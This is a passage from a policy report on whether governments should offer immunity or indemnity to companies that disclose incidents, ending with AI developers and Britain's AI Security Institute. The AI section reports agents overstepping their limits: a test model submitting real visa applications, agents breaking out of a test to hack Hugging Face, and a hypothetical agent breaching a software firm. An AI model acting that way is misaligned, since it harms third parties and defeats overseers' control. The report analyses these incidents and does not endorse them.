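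The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shows that immunity may achieve little when companies have no penalty to fear for staying silent. The government opened a free automated exchange for threat information in 2016. The table gives figures from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general.

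| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Threat indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

Between 2020 and 2024, the numbers of federal and non-federal participants in the exchange each fell by about 65 per cent. The immunity was in force throughout, so its absence cannot explain the decline. Federal agencies have little to fear from private lawsuits over sharing, which suggests that both groups left for other reasons. Auditors blamed the agency that runs the exchange for having no strategy to recruit and keep participants, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues*.

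The audits do not show that immunity is useless, because participation might have fallen further without it, and companies can share threats through industry groups that the exchange's figures do not cover. The inspector general asked 135 participants for their views and heard back from only ten, all private organisations. Those it interviewed found the exchange useful, but the many that had left might have answered differently.

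The number of indicators is an even worse guide to the programme's success than the number of participants. The total fell by more than 90 per cent between 2021 and 2022, mainly because one federal body stopped sharing. It recovered in 2024 mainly because one cybersecurity company joined in March and supplied 89 per cent of the indicators in the public collection. The 2024 total is therefore a poor basis for judging the government's grant of immunity, because it largely reflects one company's decision to join.

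### When more reports contain less information

Participants told the cybersecurity agency that they could handle the volume of indicators but struggled to find those relevant to their industry. An earlier audit, DHS OIG (2020), attributed the information's limited quality partly to how few participants shared any indicators.

Banks have an incentive to over-report, because they face heavy penalties for failing to report a suspicious transaction and few for reporting an innocent one. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) models how this can make their reports less useful.

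Suppose a bank spends $100 on each report, and each unreported case of money laundering costs it an average of $1,000 in fines, after allowing for the chance that nobody notices. The bank will report a transaction if it thinks the chance of laundering is more than 10 per cent. If the government increases the fines a hundredfold, the bank will report any transaction with more than a 0.1 per cent chance.

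Suppose that the bank has 100 transactions with a 20 per cent chance of laundering and 10,000 with a 0.5 per cent chance. Under the lower fines, it files 100 reports, and about 20 of them identify real laundering. Under the higher fines, it files 10,100 reports, and about 70 of them identify real laundering. The higher fines give the government more information in total, but if it can investigate only 100 reports and cannot tell which are most likely to involve laundering, it will find about 20 cases under the lower fines and probably one or none under the higher fines.

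Takáts suggested lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report, which would give them a reason to leave out the weakest ones. Full immunity has the opposite effect, because a bank that customers can't sue over a baseless report has less reason to check its facts first. This is a practical argument for the good-faith condition in British law, though a bank that fears a lawsuit may also fail to report a real crime.

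Stricter supervision does not always produce worse reports. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) used confidential data on Italian banks to compare changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at other banks. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities followed up with an intervention, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This only partly tests the theory, because an inspector can also teach a bank what a useful report looks like, which a larger fine cannot do.

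### The small violations that companies confess

The EPA promoted its Audit Policy by announcing that, by October 1999, about 670 organisations had used it to disclose actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, examined what these companies disclosed by comparing about 3,400 violations in 137 self-reported cases with roughly 21,000 from ordinary enforcement between 1994 and 1999.

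Failures to file reports or keep records made up 91.5 per cent of the self-reported violations, but only 17 per cent of those the EPA found itself. For example, the telephone company GTE disclosed 511 failures to tell the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. Such failures can be serious, because firefighters need to know which chemicals are in a building. But the proposed fines suggest that most of the self-reported violations were minor. Before any discount for reporting, they averaged $5,674 per violation, compared with $17,800 in cases the EPA decided itself and $527,236 in cases that went to court.

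Some of this difference is deliberate, since the policy excludes violations that caused or might cause serious harm. The way the EPA calculates its discount probably matters too. The EPA can waive the entire part of a fine that reflects how serious the violation was, but the company still has to pay the part that takes away the money it saved by breaking the rules.

Pfaff and Sanchirico show that a company gains from reporting a violation only if the gravity part's share of the fine is larger than the company's chance of escaping discovery. Suppose a factory saved $600,000 by not replacing a broken filter, and the gravity part of its fine is $400,000. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the EPA will find out, silence costs an average of $200,000, which is 20 per cent of the full $1 million fine. Reporting costs $600,000, so the factory keeps quiet. GTE had saved only $52,264 by failing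 to file its paperwork, and the gravity part of its fine was $2.38 million. With the same chance of discovery, silence would have cost it about $490,000, more than nine times the cost of reporting.

The EPA could attract reports of worse violations by letting companies keep the money they saved by breaking the rules, but companies would then profit from violations until they reported themselves. The example of the $12 million safety system involves the same conflict.

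The risk of private lawsuits may also discourage companies from reporting serious violations. American environmental laws allow citizens to sue polluters in some circumstances. A company that corrects and discloses a paperwork failure is generally safe from such lawsuits, while one that admits to an illegal discharge gives its neighbours evidence they could use in court. Pfaff and Sanchirico did not have the data to test which explanation was right. They also could not rule out that some companies disclose minor violations to distract the EPA from major ones.

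Even a company's report of its own minor violation may tell a regulator something useful about the company. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that facilities that joined the Audit Policy later had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution, on average, and that regulators inspected them less. They found strong evidence of both effects at facilities with clean records, but not at those with a history of violations. A regulator could therefore use these reports to decide which companies with clean records need less attention, but would be unwise to relax its inspections of a company with a poor record just because it had reported a violation. The facilities also chose to take part, so some might have improved without the policy.

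Timing also affects the value of a report. Zhou and Gartner examined 16 years of European Commission cartel decisions in *Delays in Leniency Application* and found that members often asked for leniency long after the cartel had collapsed. Such a confession can help the authorities punish the other members and help customers recover their money, but it comes too late to stop the overcharging. It is fair to count it as a success of the leniency programme, but the public gains less from it than from a report that ends a cartel.

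### Whether protected companies take less care

Few researchers have measured whether protection for reports makes companies more careless. The most direct evidence comes from American states, many of which went further than the EPA in the 1990s. Some gave companies complete immunity from penalties for environmental violations they reported. Some created an "audit privilege", which keeps a company's own environmental audit out of court even if no lawyer was involved, and many states did both.

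*Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) compared toxic emissions from 93 industries across the 50 states between 1989 and 2003, controlling for lasting differences between industries and states and for nationwide changes. Audit privilege was associated with a fall in emissions of about 15.7 per cent, and complete immunity with a rise of about 11.7 per cent. Controlling for earlier emissions as well reduced these estimates to a fall of 8.1 per cent and a rise of 4.5 per cent. More limited discounts for small businesses were associated with a fall of about 9 to 11 per cent.

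These results match the worked example. Audit privilege makes it safer for a company to look for its mistakes, but the company still faces a penalty for what it finds. Complete immunity removes that penalty, so the company has less reason to prevent mistakes. *Self-Policing Statutes* (Guerrero and Innes, 2013), the published version of the study, again found that audit privilege tended to reduce pollution.

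The estimates deserve some caution. Of the 22 states with immunity laws, 20 also had audit privilege, so the researchers had few examples of immunity on its own. Added together, their two main estimates imply that a state with both laws would have had about 4 per cent less pollution than a state with neither, which is much less alarming for supporters of immunity. The emissions figures also came from companies' own reports to the government. Failures to file those reports made up 13 per cent of the violations in Pfaff and Sanchirico's sample, so a law that encouraged companies to correct their paperwork could have increased recorded pollution without any change in actual emissions.

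The direction of the findings is still plausible, and it supports partial over complete protection. A government that wants companies to examine themselves can give those examinations legal protection and still hold the companies liable for the harm they cause.

### A hospital that disclosed without protection

These schemes all assume that admitting a mistake will cost a company more than hiding it. The University of Michigan's health system tested that assumption when it began telling patients about medical errors in 2001. It investigated complaints and injuries and explained to patients what had happened. It apologised and offered compensation if its care had been at fault, and defended the case if it concluded that the care had been reasonable. The state did not indemnify the university or give it any new immunity for these admissions.

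Allen Kachalia and colleagues compared legal claims against the university before and after the change, using records from 1995 to 2007. New claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 a month for every 100,000 patient visits and other encounters, and lawsuits fell from about 2.1 to 0.75. The typical claim took just under a year to resolve, down from 16 months. The total cost of liability, adjusted for the number of patients, fell by 59 per cent.

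The university's managers had expected to pay for some errors that patients might never have discovered, but openness seems to have cost the university less than its old approach. One likely reason is that some patients sue mainly to find out what happened. Another is that an early offer avoids years of legal fees.

The study had no comparison group, however, and malpractice claims may have been falling across Michigan in the later years. Michigan law also requires patients to give about six months' notice before suing, which gave the university time to investigate and make an offer. A later study of similar programmes at four Massachusetts hospitals found improvements in claims and legal costs at some of them, but compensation did not generally fall. The programmes did not worsen liability trends at any of the four.

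The university also had advantages that many companies lack. It employed its doctors and insured itself, so one organisation could decide to admit an error and pay for it. A company with an outside insurer may lose its cover if it admits fault without the insurer's consent. The university's patients often needed further treatment from the same doctors, and many wanted an explanation as well as money. A bank that has lost £20 million through a supplier's faulty code is unlikely to accept an apology in place of compensation.

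## What AI developers have asked for and what governments have offered

The University of Michigan's hospitals admitted their mistakes without any new protection from the state, and some AI developers have done the same. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but when the copy failed to load, it found and submitted the real one on a live website, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of the applications, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

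In the summer, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI and other developers later admitted to similar incidents. Constantin reports that many of these admissions came weeks or months after the incidents, and that outside researchers sometimes discovered the incidents first.

The table shows the main protections that AI developers requested and governments offered in 2025 and 2026. None of them would clearly protect a developer from disclosure liability, such as a customer's claim for breach of confidence.

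| Request or offer | What the developer would disclose | What it would be protected from | Public money |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's proposal, March 2025 | Its models, to the federal government | State AI rules and the penalties for breaking them | None |
| Federal RISE Act, June 2025 | Technical documents, to the public | Underlying liability for errors when professionals use AI | None |
| Illinois SB 3444, 2026 | Safety reports, to the public | Underlying liability for the largest disasters | None |
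| "Liability shield", September 2026 | Not specified | Apparently underlying liability for a catastrophe | Unclear |
| Task force's advice, November 2026 | Security incidents, to the government | Regulatory penalties | None |
| Presidential memorandum, December 2026 | Cyber incidents and flaws, to the government | Mainly regulatory penalties | None |

### What developers already have to report

No US federal statute specifically requires AI developers to report incidents involving their models. California and the European Union have such laws, and New York's is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report after a breakout. One reason is that the laws cover only the most serious incidents.

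California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that only the largest models reach. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", which means one of the following:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
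- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm, where "catastrophic" means that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and not during a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

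California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper by the research organisation GovAI. Because the breach caused no deaths, injuries or catastrophe, only the clause on deception could have applied, and that clause requires evidence about future risk that an outsider would struggle to obtain. OpenAI also notified the EU authorities. GovAI criticises the EU's rules for not requiring an independent investigation after such a report.

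| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A critical safety incident | Broadly similar to California's | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days |
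| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests | At least the state's general exemption for trade secrets | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for developers with revenue above $500 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

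These confidentiality rules limit what the public sees, but officials can still share the reports. California's Office of Emergency Services can pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The federal cyber-reporting act of 2022 will stop victims from using reports as evidence, but California's law doesn't. A developer that complies by reporting a fatal loss of control may therefore help the victims' families to sue it.

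A legal duty to report largely protects a developer from claims for breach of confidence. But California's duty does not cover incidents like the Hugging Face breach, so a developer that reports one to the state does so voluntarily and cannot use the duty as a defence. Reports of near misses therefore have the weakest legal protection. NASA's aviation scheme was designed to collect such reports because they reveal a danger before anyone is hurt.

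### Immunity for companies that publish safety information

In March 2025 OpenAI suggested that the federal government should shield AI companies from state regulation if they voluntarily shared their models with it. This is the clearest case of a leading developer asking a government for legal protection in return for information. The protection would have removed the risk of penalties from state regulators, but it would not by itself have stopped an injured person from suing for negligence. It would have cost the government nothing.

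Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. The bill would make developers immune from civil claims over errors their AI products make when "learned professionals", such as doctors and lawyers, use them to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish documents describing how the model works, the instructions that shape its behaviour and its known failures. The developer could leave out trade secrets unrelated to safety.

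Suppose a developer learns on 1 March that its diagnostic tool often misses a certain kind of tumour. Under the bill, it would have 30 days to update its documents. If it did, and a doctor who relied on the tool missed such a tumour in May, the patient could sue the doctor but not the developer. If the developer kept quiet and the undisclosed fault caused the harm, it would lose its immunity. It would also lose immunity for fraud, recklessness or wilful misconduct.

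The bill therefore has a better condition for forfeiting immunity than the PREP Act, which lets a vaccine maker that hid safety information keep its immunity if the government never takes action. The bill's weakness is that a doctor may not understand a long technical document well enough to avoid the failures it describes. If the doctor took reasonable care, the patient may have nobody to sue.

Illinois SB 3444 would protect the developer of a frontier model from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. The protection would apply only if the developer had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill. Anthropic opposed it, arguing that transparency laws should not give companies a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

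Under the Illinois bill's threshold, if a model's failure killed 60 people and did little other damage, their families could sue the developer under ordinary law, but if it killed 150, the families might have no claim against a developer that had been merely careless. The federal Price-Anderson Act also caps liability for nuclear accidents, but it provides about $16 billion for victims before the cap applies, while the Illinois bill would create no fund.

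Both bills reward companies for informing the public, but not all safety information should be made public. A developer that discovers a way to make its model help with cyberattacks should tell the authorities quickly but not publish the method. Neither bill would protect the developer from legal claims caused by that confidential report.

### The dispute over a "liability shield"

In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that AI companies had asked the government to take over their liability, "and we will not do that." *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) quotes him as saying that the companies wanted a "liability shield" while warning of a 10 per cent chance that they could destroy the world. He called this "good business for them, bad business for the American people."

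In Pringle's account of their public statements, however, neither Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, nor Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was asking for immunity or public money. Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. He suggested that they would need the US government's support to coordinate internationally and make safety standards legally binding. Altman said governments should understand the technology and "put guardrails" around it. The 10 per cent figure came from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who gave it as the upper end of his estimate of the chance that AI could wipe out humanity within a decade.

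Bessent may have been referring to a private request, but its terms are unclear from what he said. A "liability shield" usually means an immunity, but Bessent also said the government could not tell the companies that it was "going to take responsibility", which sounds more like an indemnity. Either would cover harm done by AI. He did not suggest that the companies wanted protection for telling a regulator about a problem, or that they would withhold information without it.

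His objection was mainly about moral hazard. He argued that the companies control the risk and "can slow down any time they want to," and he held OpenAI's management responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. This is a strong argument against covering all the harm a developer causes, but it has less force against protecting disclosure, since the developer could still have to pay for the attack itself. A company that slows down on its own may also lose business to a rival, which is why Amodei wanted rules that would bind everyone.

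An agreement to slow down could create a different legal problem, because competitors that jointly delay their products may break antitrust law even if they do so for safety. The companies' critics also attacked the idea of an antitrust waiver. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, objected to it, and OpenAI said that it did not need one. Such a waiver would not pay for harm or protect a company that reported its own mistake to a regulator.

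### From a warning to an offer of leniency

*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) covers the 29 September announcement of an executive order and an agreement with the AI industry. Vice President J.D. Vance made clear at the time that the White House preferred to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. On 3 December the companies and the administration set deadlines for four of the agreement's goals, including one at the end of the month for hiring outside safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). An auditor who found something dangerous might still need the developer's permission to tell the government, because the agreement is not binding and so would not override a confidentiality clause.

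The administration also set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, using President Trump's preferred term for AI. Anthropic's visa applications prompted its first "action", according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). In October it said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as quoted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

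The task force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for reporting incidents, and three federal agencies published voluntary advice on preparing for them. A task force cannot create a legal duty by announcing one, so in the meantime a developer that followed the October instruction would probably be making a voluntary disclosure, much like the software supplier answering a telephone call from the PRA. If the developer revealed a customer's secrets, it could not safely tell a court that the law had required it to.

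The task force took a softer approach when it met on 12 November. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* gives the most detailed account of its advice. Officials reportedly told federal agencies that their existing punishment standards might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing information. They urged the agencies to set explicit limits on regulatory liability for companies that voluntarily reported serious security incidents. These limits would last 12 months and perhaps longer.

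Emergent is a software company, and its account relies on an unnamed official and dates the meeting two days late. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) gives the account some support, reporting that the task force encouraged regulators not to crack down on AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks. According to Constantin, however, the meeting's discussion of legal protection was about banks, energy companies and other critical services. She mentions AI developers only in connection with new reporting standards.

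A bank attacked by an AI agent is a victim, but the agent's developer may have caused the attack. Regulators have good reason to be lenient with a bank that reports an attack promptly. They should be more careful about excusing a developer whose poor security let the agent escape, because the threat of a penalty gives developers a reason to contain future agents.

Under either account, the advice covers penalties from federal regulators and involves no public money. Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI, and state authorities could still bring their own cases.

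Leniency of this kind may still be enough in some cases. For the company in the earlier example, which had caused $30 million of harm, a full waiver of the fine would make reporting cheaper than silence only if the chance of discovery was above 37.5 per cent. The chance may well be that high when an AI agent breaks into another company's systems, because the agent leaves evidence there and outsiders have already discovered several such incidents. It is probably much lower for a failure that happens entirely inside the developer's own systems.

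### The memorandum of 7 December

The president's memorandum directs federal agencies to "immediately review" their policies on cybersecurity flaws, incidents and reporting, according to *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026). Agencies must then take any lawful steps needed to encourage companies to share information voluntarily with the government and with one another.

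Stan (2026) explains in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* that the memorandum covers incidents companies are not legally required to disclose. Under the memorandum, agencies are to propose ways to reduce the liability that reporting can bring, but companies remain responsible for fixing the flaws they report and strengthening their defences. According to 정 (2026), in *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진*, the protection is for people and companies that report a flaw or incident in order to repair damage or prevent further damage.

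News reports differ on what the memorandum's 12-month period means. The News International's *White House sends urgent message to private sector* (2026) describes the memorandum as a temporary measure covering the next year. The Korean article by 정 treats the 12 months as the agencies' deadline for producing new measures. If the Korean article is correct, a company that reports an incident in January 2027 might do so months before its regulator has decided what protection to offer.

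A company would also need to know whether the protection lasts beyond the 12 months. The federal government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty. If an agency merely decided not to bring cases during 2027, a later administration could use a report from that year to bring one in 2030. A written promise never to penalise the company for the reported incident would be much safer.

A president acting alone can provide less protection than the term "safe harbour" suggests. A presidential memorandum can direct how federal agencies use the powers Congress has given them, but it cannot bar private lawsuits, cancel a contract or stop a state attorney general from bringing a case. Such memoranda also normally state that they create no rights enforceable in court, so a company would have to rely on whatever each agency adopted.

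The memorandum is a poor substitute for the cyber information-sharing act of 2015, which was due to lapse four days later. The News International reports that the White House wanted something in place in case Congress failed to renew the act. If it lapsed, federal agencies could promise not to bring antitrust cases over shared threat information, but a company's customers could still sue. This helps explain why 35 industry groups were asking Congress for an extension (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*).

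The memorandum covers reports of incidents as well as the technical details of threats and security flaws that the 2015 act protects. A developer whose agent had attacked another company could perhaps rely on it when explaining how the agent escaped, what it did and how the developer responded. But the memorandum deals with cybersecurity, so a developer that found its model could help someone make a biological weapon might get no protection from it.

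It is also unclear which reports would count as voluntary. If California's law requires a developer to report an incident to the state, a federal agency could argue that the developer was legally obliged to disclose it and so does not qualify for leniency. Developers might then get the least protection for reporting the most serious incidents. The agencies could avoid this by protecting anyone who reports to them without a federal duty to do so.

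On 3 December, the Justice Department published a memo on companies' use of AI, stating that it would not act as a "general regulator" but would investigate and prosecute misconduct. The department expects companies to have controls that detect problems quickly and to fix what they find, according to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026). Under a separate policy, its Criminal Division normally declines to prosecute a company that promptly reports its own crime, cooperates fully and repairs the damage, unless there are aggravating circumstances. The company must still give up its profits from the crime and compensate victims, so the policy reduces the penalty for confessing without making victims or taxpayers bear the loss.

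### Has any developer asked for an indemnity first?

No AI developer is publicly known to have refused to inform a regulator until a government promised to pay its resulting losses. The closest public discussion came in November 2025, when Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen, who had raised the example of nuclear power, that the government would end up as the "insurer of last resort" for AI. Altman later explained that he had meant a disaster too large for anyone else to handle, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and that he did not think the government should write insurance policies for AI companies. Such policies would have covered harm and had no connection to giving information to regulators.

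That same month, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government could "backstop" the financing of the company's chips, then said OpenAI was not seeking this. Such a guarantee would have created a contingent liability for taxpayers, but it would have protected lenders if OpenAI failed to repay them.

A developer might plausibly ask for an indemnity in Britain, where no law gives regulators general access to developers' information and they depend heavily on cooperation. In July 2026 Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, wrote to Dame Meg Hillier, the chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, about the risks that frontier AI poses to banks (Bailey, 2026). He described direct contact with leading AI companies and said that more international cooperation was needed. He mentioned no request for an indemnity and no case of a developer withholding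 information for fear of being sued.

This is weak evidence that nobody has asked. Hillier's questions were about cybersecurity, and Bailey wrote that he could not publish confidential information about individual firms. A developer could have asked the Treasury or the science department privately. If ministers had agreed to an indemnity, they might have told Parliament only through a confidential letter to two committee chairs. They would not have had to give notice of a request they turned down.

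## What an indemnity would change in the oversight of AI developers

A developer that asked British ministers for an indemnity would probably want it to cover information requested by the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in November 2023 to study the risks of advanced AI. AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before their release. But it has no legal power to make companies share their models, so it depends on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri explain in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026).

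In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* that voluntary cooperation was not enough, because it guarantees neither access to new models before release nor disclosure of incidents. The committee found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including no power to obtain models, no compulsory incident reporting and inadequate redress for victims. It did not list a lack of legal protection for companies that disclose information.

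Developers' own promises leave them plenty of room to withhold information. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's policy that, if a model poses a serious, unmitigated risk to the public, "we aim to share relevant information" with governments, where appropriate and subject to confidentiality.

### A request for incident logs

Suppose an American developer's AI agent, while working for a British bank, ignores its restrictions and breaks into a software company's systems. AISI hears about this and asks the developer for the logs of everything the agent did. The logs contain the bank's confidential files, its customers' personal details, and descriptions of five unrepaired flaws in widely used software.

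The developer's disclosure liability is the £10 million the bank would sue for if the developer disclosed the bank's files. Its underlying liability is the £40 million the hacked company wants for the break-in.

A request of this kind failed in August 2026. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic for the logs of several cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Anthropic replied two weeks later without releasing them, according to a follow-up letter from Casar (2026). He complained that the company had also not told him how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year. Anthropic had committed to an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

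Casar does not report that Anthropic gave legal liability as its reason. A developer might also withhold logs to protect commercial secrets, hide flaws from attackers or avoid embarrassment, and an indemnity would not remove those concerns.

### Four ways to obtain the logs

If the British government indemnified the developer against disclosure liability, the developer would be covered wherever the bank sued for its £10 million. This is an advantage when the developer is American and its contracts may be subject to American law. The indemnity would not cover the hacked company's £40 million claim.

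If the bank had a one-in-twenty chance of winning its £10 million claim, the normal fee for the indemnity would be at least £500,000. A developer would have little reason to pay that to help AISI, so the government would probably have to waive the fee. A £10 million claim also may not matter much to a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

An immunity for the report would need an Act of Parliament and would leave the bank to bear its own loss. It would bind British courts, but an American court might not apply it to a contract governed by American law. Parliament could also stop the hacked company from using AISI's copy of the logs as evidence, as the US cyber-reporting act of 2022 does for reports of attacks. The company could still use its own records and demand the original logs from the developer.

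A legal power to compel disclosure would give the developer a good defence against the bank in an English court and a lawful basis for sending personal data under British law. It would also be the only one of the four remedies that penalised refusal. But its reach would be limited because, as the committee notes, most of the leading models come from American and Chinese companies outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could make cooperation a condition of selling AI services in Britain, but a foreign court might still reject a British order as an excuse, just as European authorities rejected the American subpoena served on SWIFT.

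The cheapest remedy is for the developer to add a term to the contract allowing it to give incident logs to named public bodies in confidence. A customer that had agreed to this would find it hard to sue in any country. The developer would have to add the term before an incident, because afterwards the bank would have good reason to refuse. The term also would not bind the hacked company or the people whose details appear in the logs.

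The developer could do a lot without any of these. AISI wants to know how the agent escaped, and it can probably learn that without reading the bank's files. The developer could eliminate most of the £10 million risk by leaving those files out of what it gives AISI.

The unrepaired flaws are harder to remove from the logs, because they explain how the agent got in. If details of these flaws leaked, attackers could use them against thousands of organisations, and paying the developer's legal bills would not prevent that. AISI would have to show that it could keep the details secure. According to LawAI (2026), AISI was one of four organisations that announced serious failures to contain AI agents in the summer of 2026. Until the flaws are repaired, AISI's staff could read that part of the logs at the developer's office without taking a copy.

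| Risk to the developer | Indemnity for disclosure | Immunity for the report | Power to compel | Contract change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank sues for breach of confidence | The state pays | Removed in British courts | Mostly removed in British courts | Removed if the bank agreed beforehand |
| A privacy regulator imposes a fine | Not normally covered | Removed only for British penalties, if the law says so | Reduced under British law | Mostly remains |
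| Attackers exploit a leaked flaw | Attack still possible, though the state may pay resulting claims | Attack still possible, and victims may bear the loss | Remains | Remains |
| The hacked company sues over the break-in | Remains | Remains, though AISI's copy may be inadmissible | Remains | Remains |
| The US government objects | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains |

In this case, the developer should start by removing the bank's files, and should use better contracts in future. An indemnity would be useful mainly if the files were essential to understanding the incident and the bank refused consent.

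### The obstacle in Washington

AISI has already had trouble with the issue in the last row of the table. In June 2026, after the US government restricted Anthropic's most advanced models, White House officials signalled that there was "zero chance" of a British exemption (Koopman, 2026, *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*). Access later resumed. At the start of September, Anthropic released another model, Mythos 5.1, only to American organisations. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed AISI. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access.

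Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. An American official explained to Politico that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). AISI regained access after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

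An indemnity could not have shortened the wait, because fear of a lawsuit did not cause it. The White House had made a request, and the developers had good commercial reasons to respect it, since the same government could restrict their exports. If the White House had issued a binding order instead, an indemnity would have required Britain to offer to pay the companies for breaking American law. A British power to compel them would have been little better, because the developers would have received contradictory instructions from two governments.

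The September request concerned models, not incident logs, but a developer would probably still consult the US government before sending a foreign government a list of unfixed flaws in American software. AISI could overcome this obstacle only through an agreement between the two governments.

### Would one indemnity lead to more?

If the US government has no objection, the bank's files are essential and the developer insists on an indemnity, the best reason to agree is speed. Only the developer has the full logs, other agents may have the same fault, and Parliament could take years to pass a law. Ministers would still have to get the Treasury's consent and notify Parliament, so an indemnity would be worthwhile only if the logs were likely to prevent further harm.

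However, taxpayers would be accepting a risk to obtain information that Parliament could require firms to provide. California already makes developers report the most serious incidents without indemnifying them. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout argues more broadly that the companies' proposals "all untether AI regulation from the law". Her examples include immunity from laws against collusion and the overriding of state laws. An indemnity for disclosure is a much smaller request, because the bank keeps its right to sue. It is defensible as a temporary measure while Parliament considers a power to compel disclosure, but ministers might feel less need for that power once they could get the information by offering an indemnity.

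An indemnity for one developer could also make others less forthcoming. Suppose the others now send AISI 20 sets of logs a year without protection, and the indemnity persuades a reluctant company to send one more. If the others respond by withholding two of the 20 until they receive the same offer, AISI is worse off. British officials would call the indemnity "repercussive" for this reason. Publishing standard terms would help, because developers could not expect better ones by holding out. It would not help with companies that had been willing to disclose without protection until they saw others receive it.

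An indemnified developer might still send only the logs that made it look good. Casar's experience shows how hard this is to challenge from outside. He could list the questions Anthropic had not answered, but he could not know what the answers would have been. A forfeiture condition is a weak threat if AISI cannot discover the omission. An independent auditor with access to the original systems could check whether the logs were complete.

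Critics of legal protection often say that it leaves victims uncompensated, which is a serious objection to an immunity, because the bank would lose its £10 million. An indemnity for disclosure would make the bank more likely to be paid and would not affect the hacked company's claim. A government could undo this advantage by agreeing to keep the logs secret from the hacked company, which might then be unable to prove who had attacked it.

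The indemnity might also make officials reluctant to act. If AISI warned the public about the agent, the bank might learn that its files were in the logs and sue, and the government would have to pay. AISI belongs to a government department, so the officials deciding whether to issue the warning could be close colleagues of those who would have to find the money. Paying claims from a separate budget would reduce the conflict. A cap would also help, because £10 million is unlikely to influence a decision about a dangerous fault. The conflict would be much worse if the indemnity covered all the harm an AI model caused, since every fault officials exposed could add billions to the government's liabilities.

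### Copying nuclear liability

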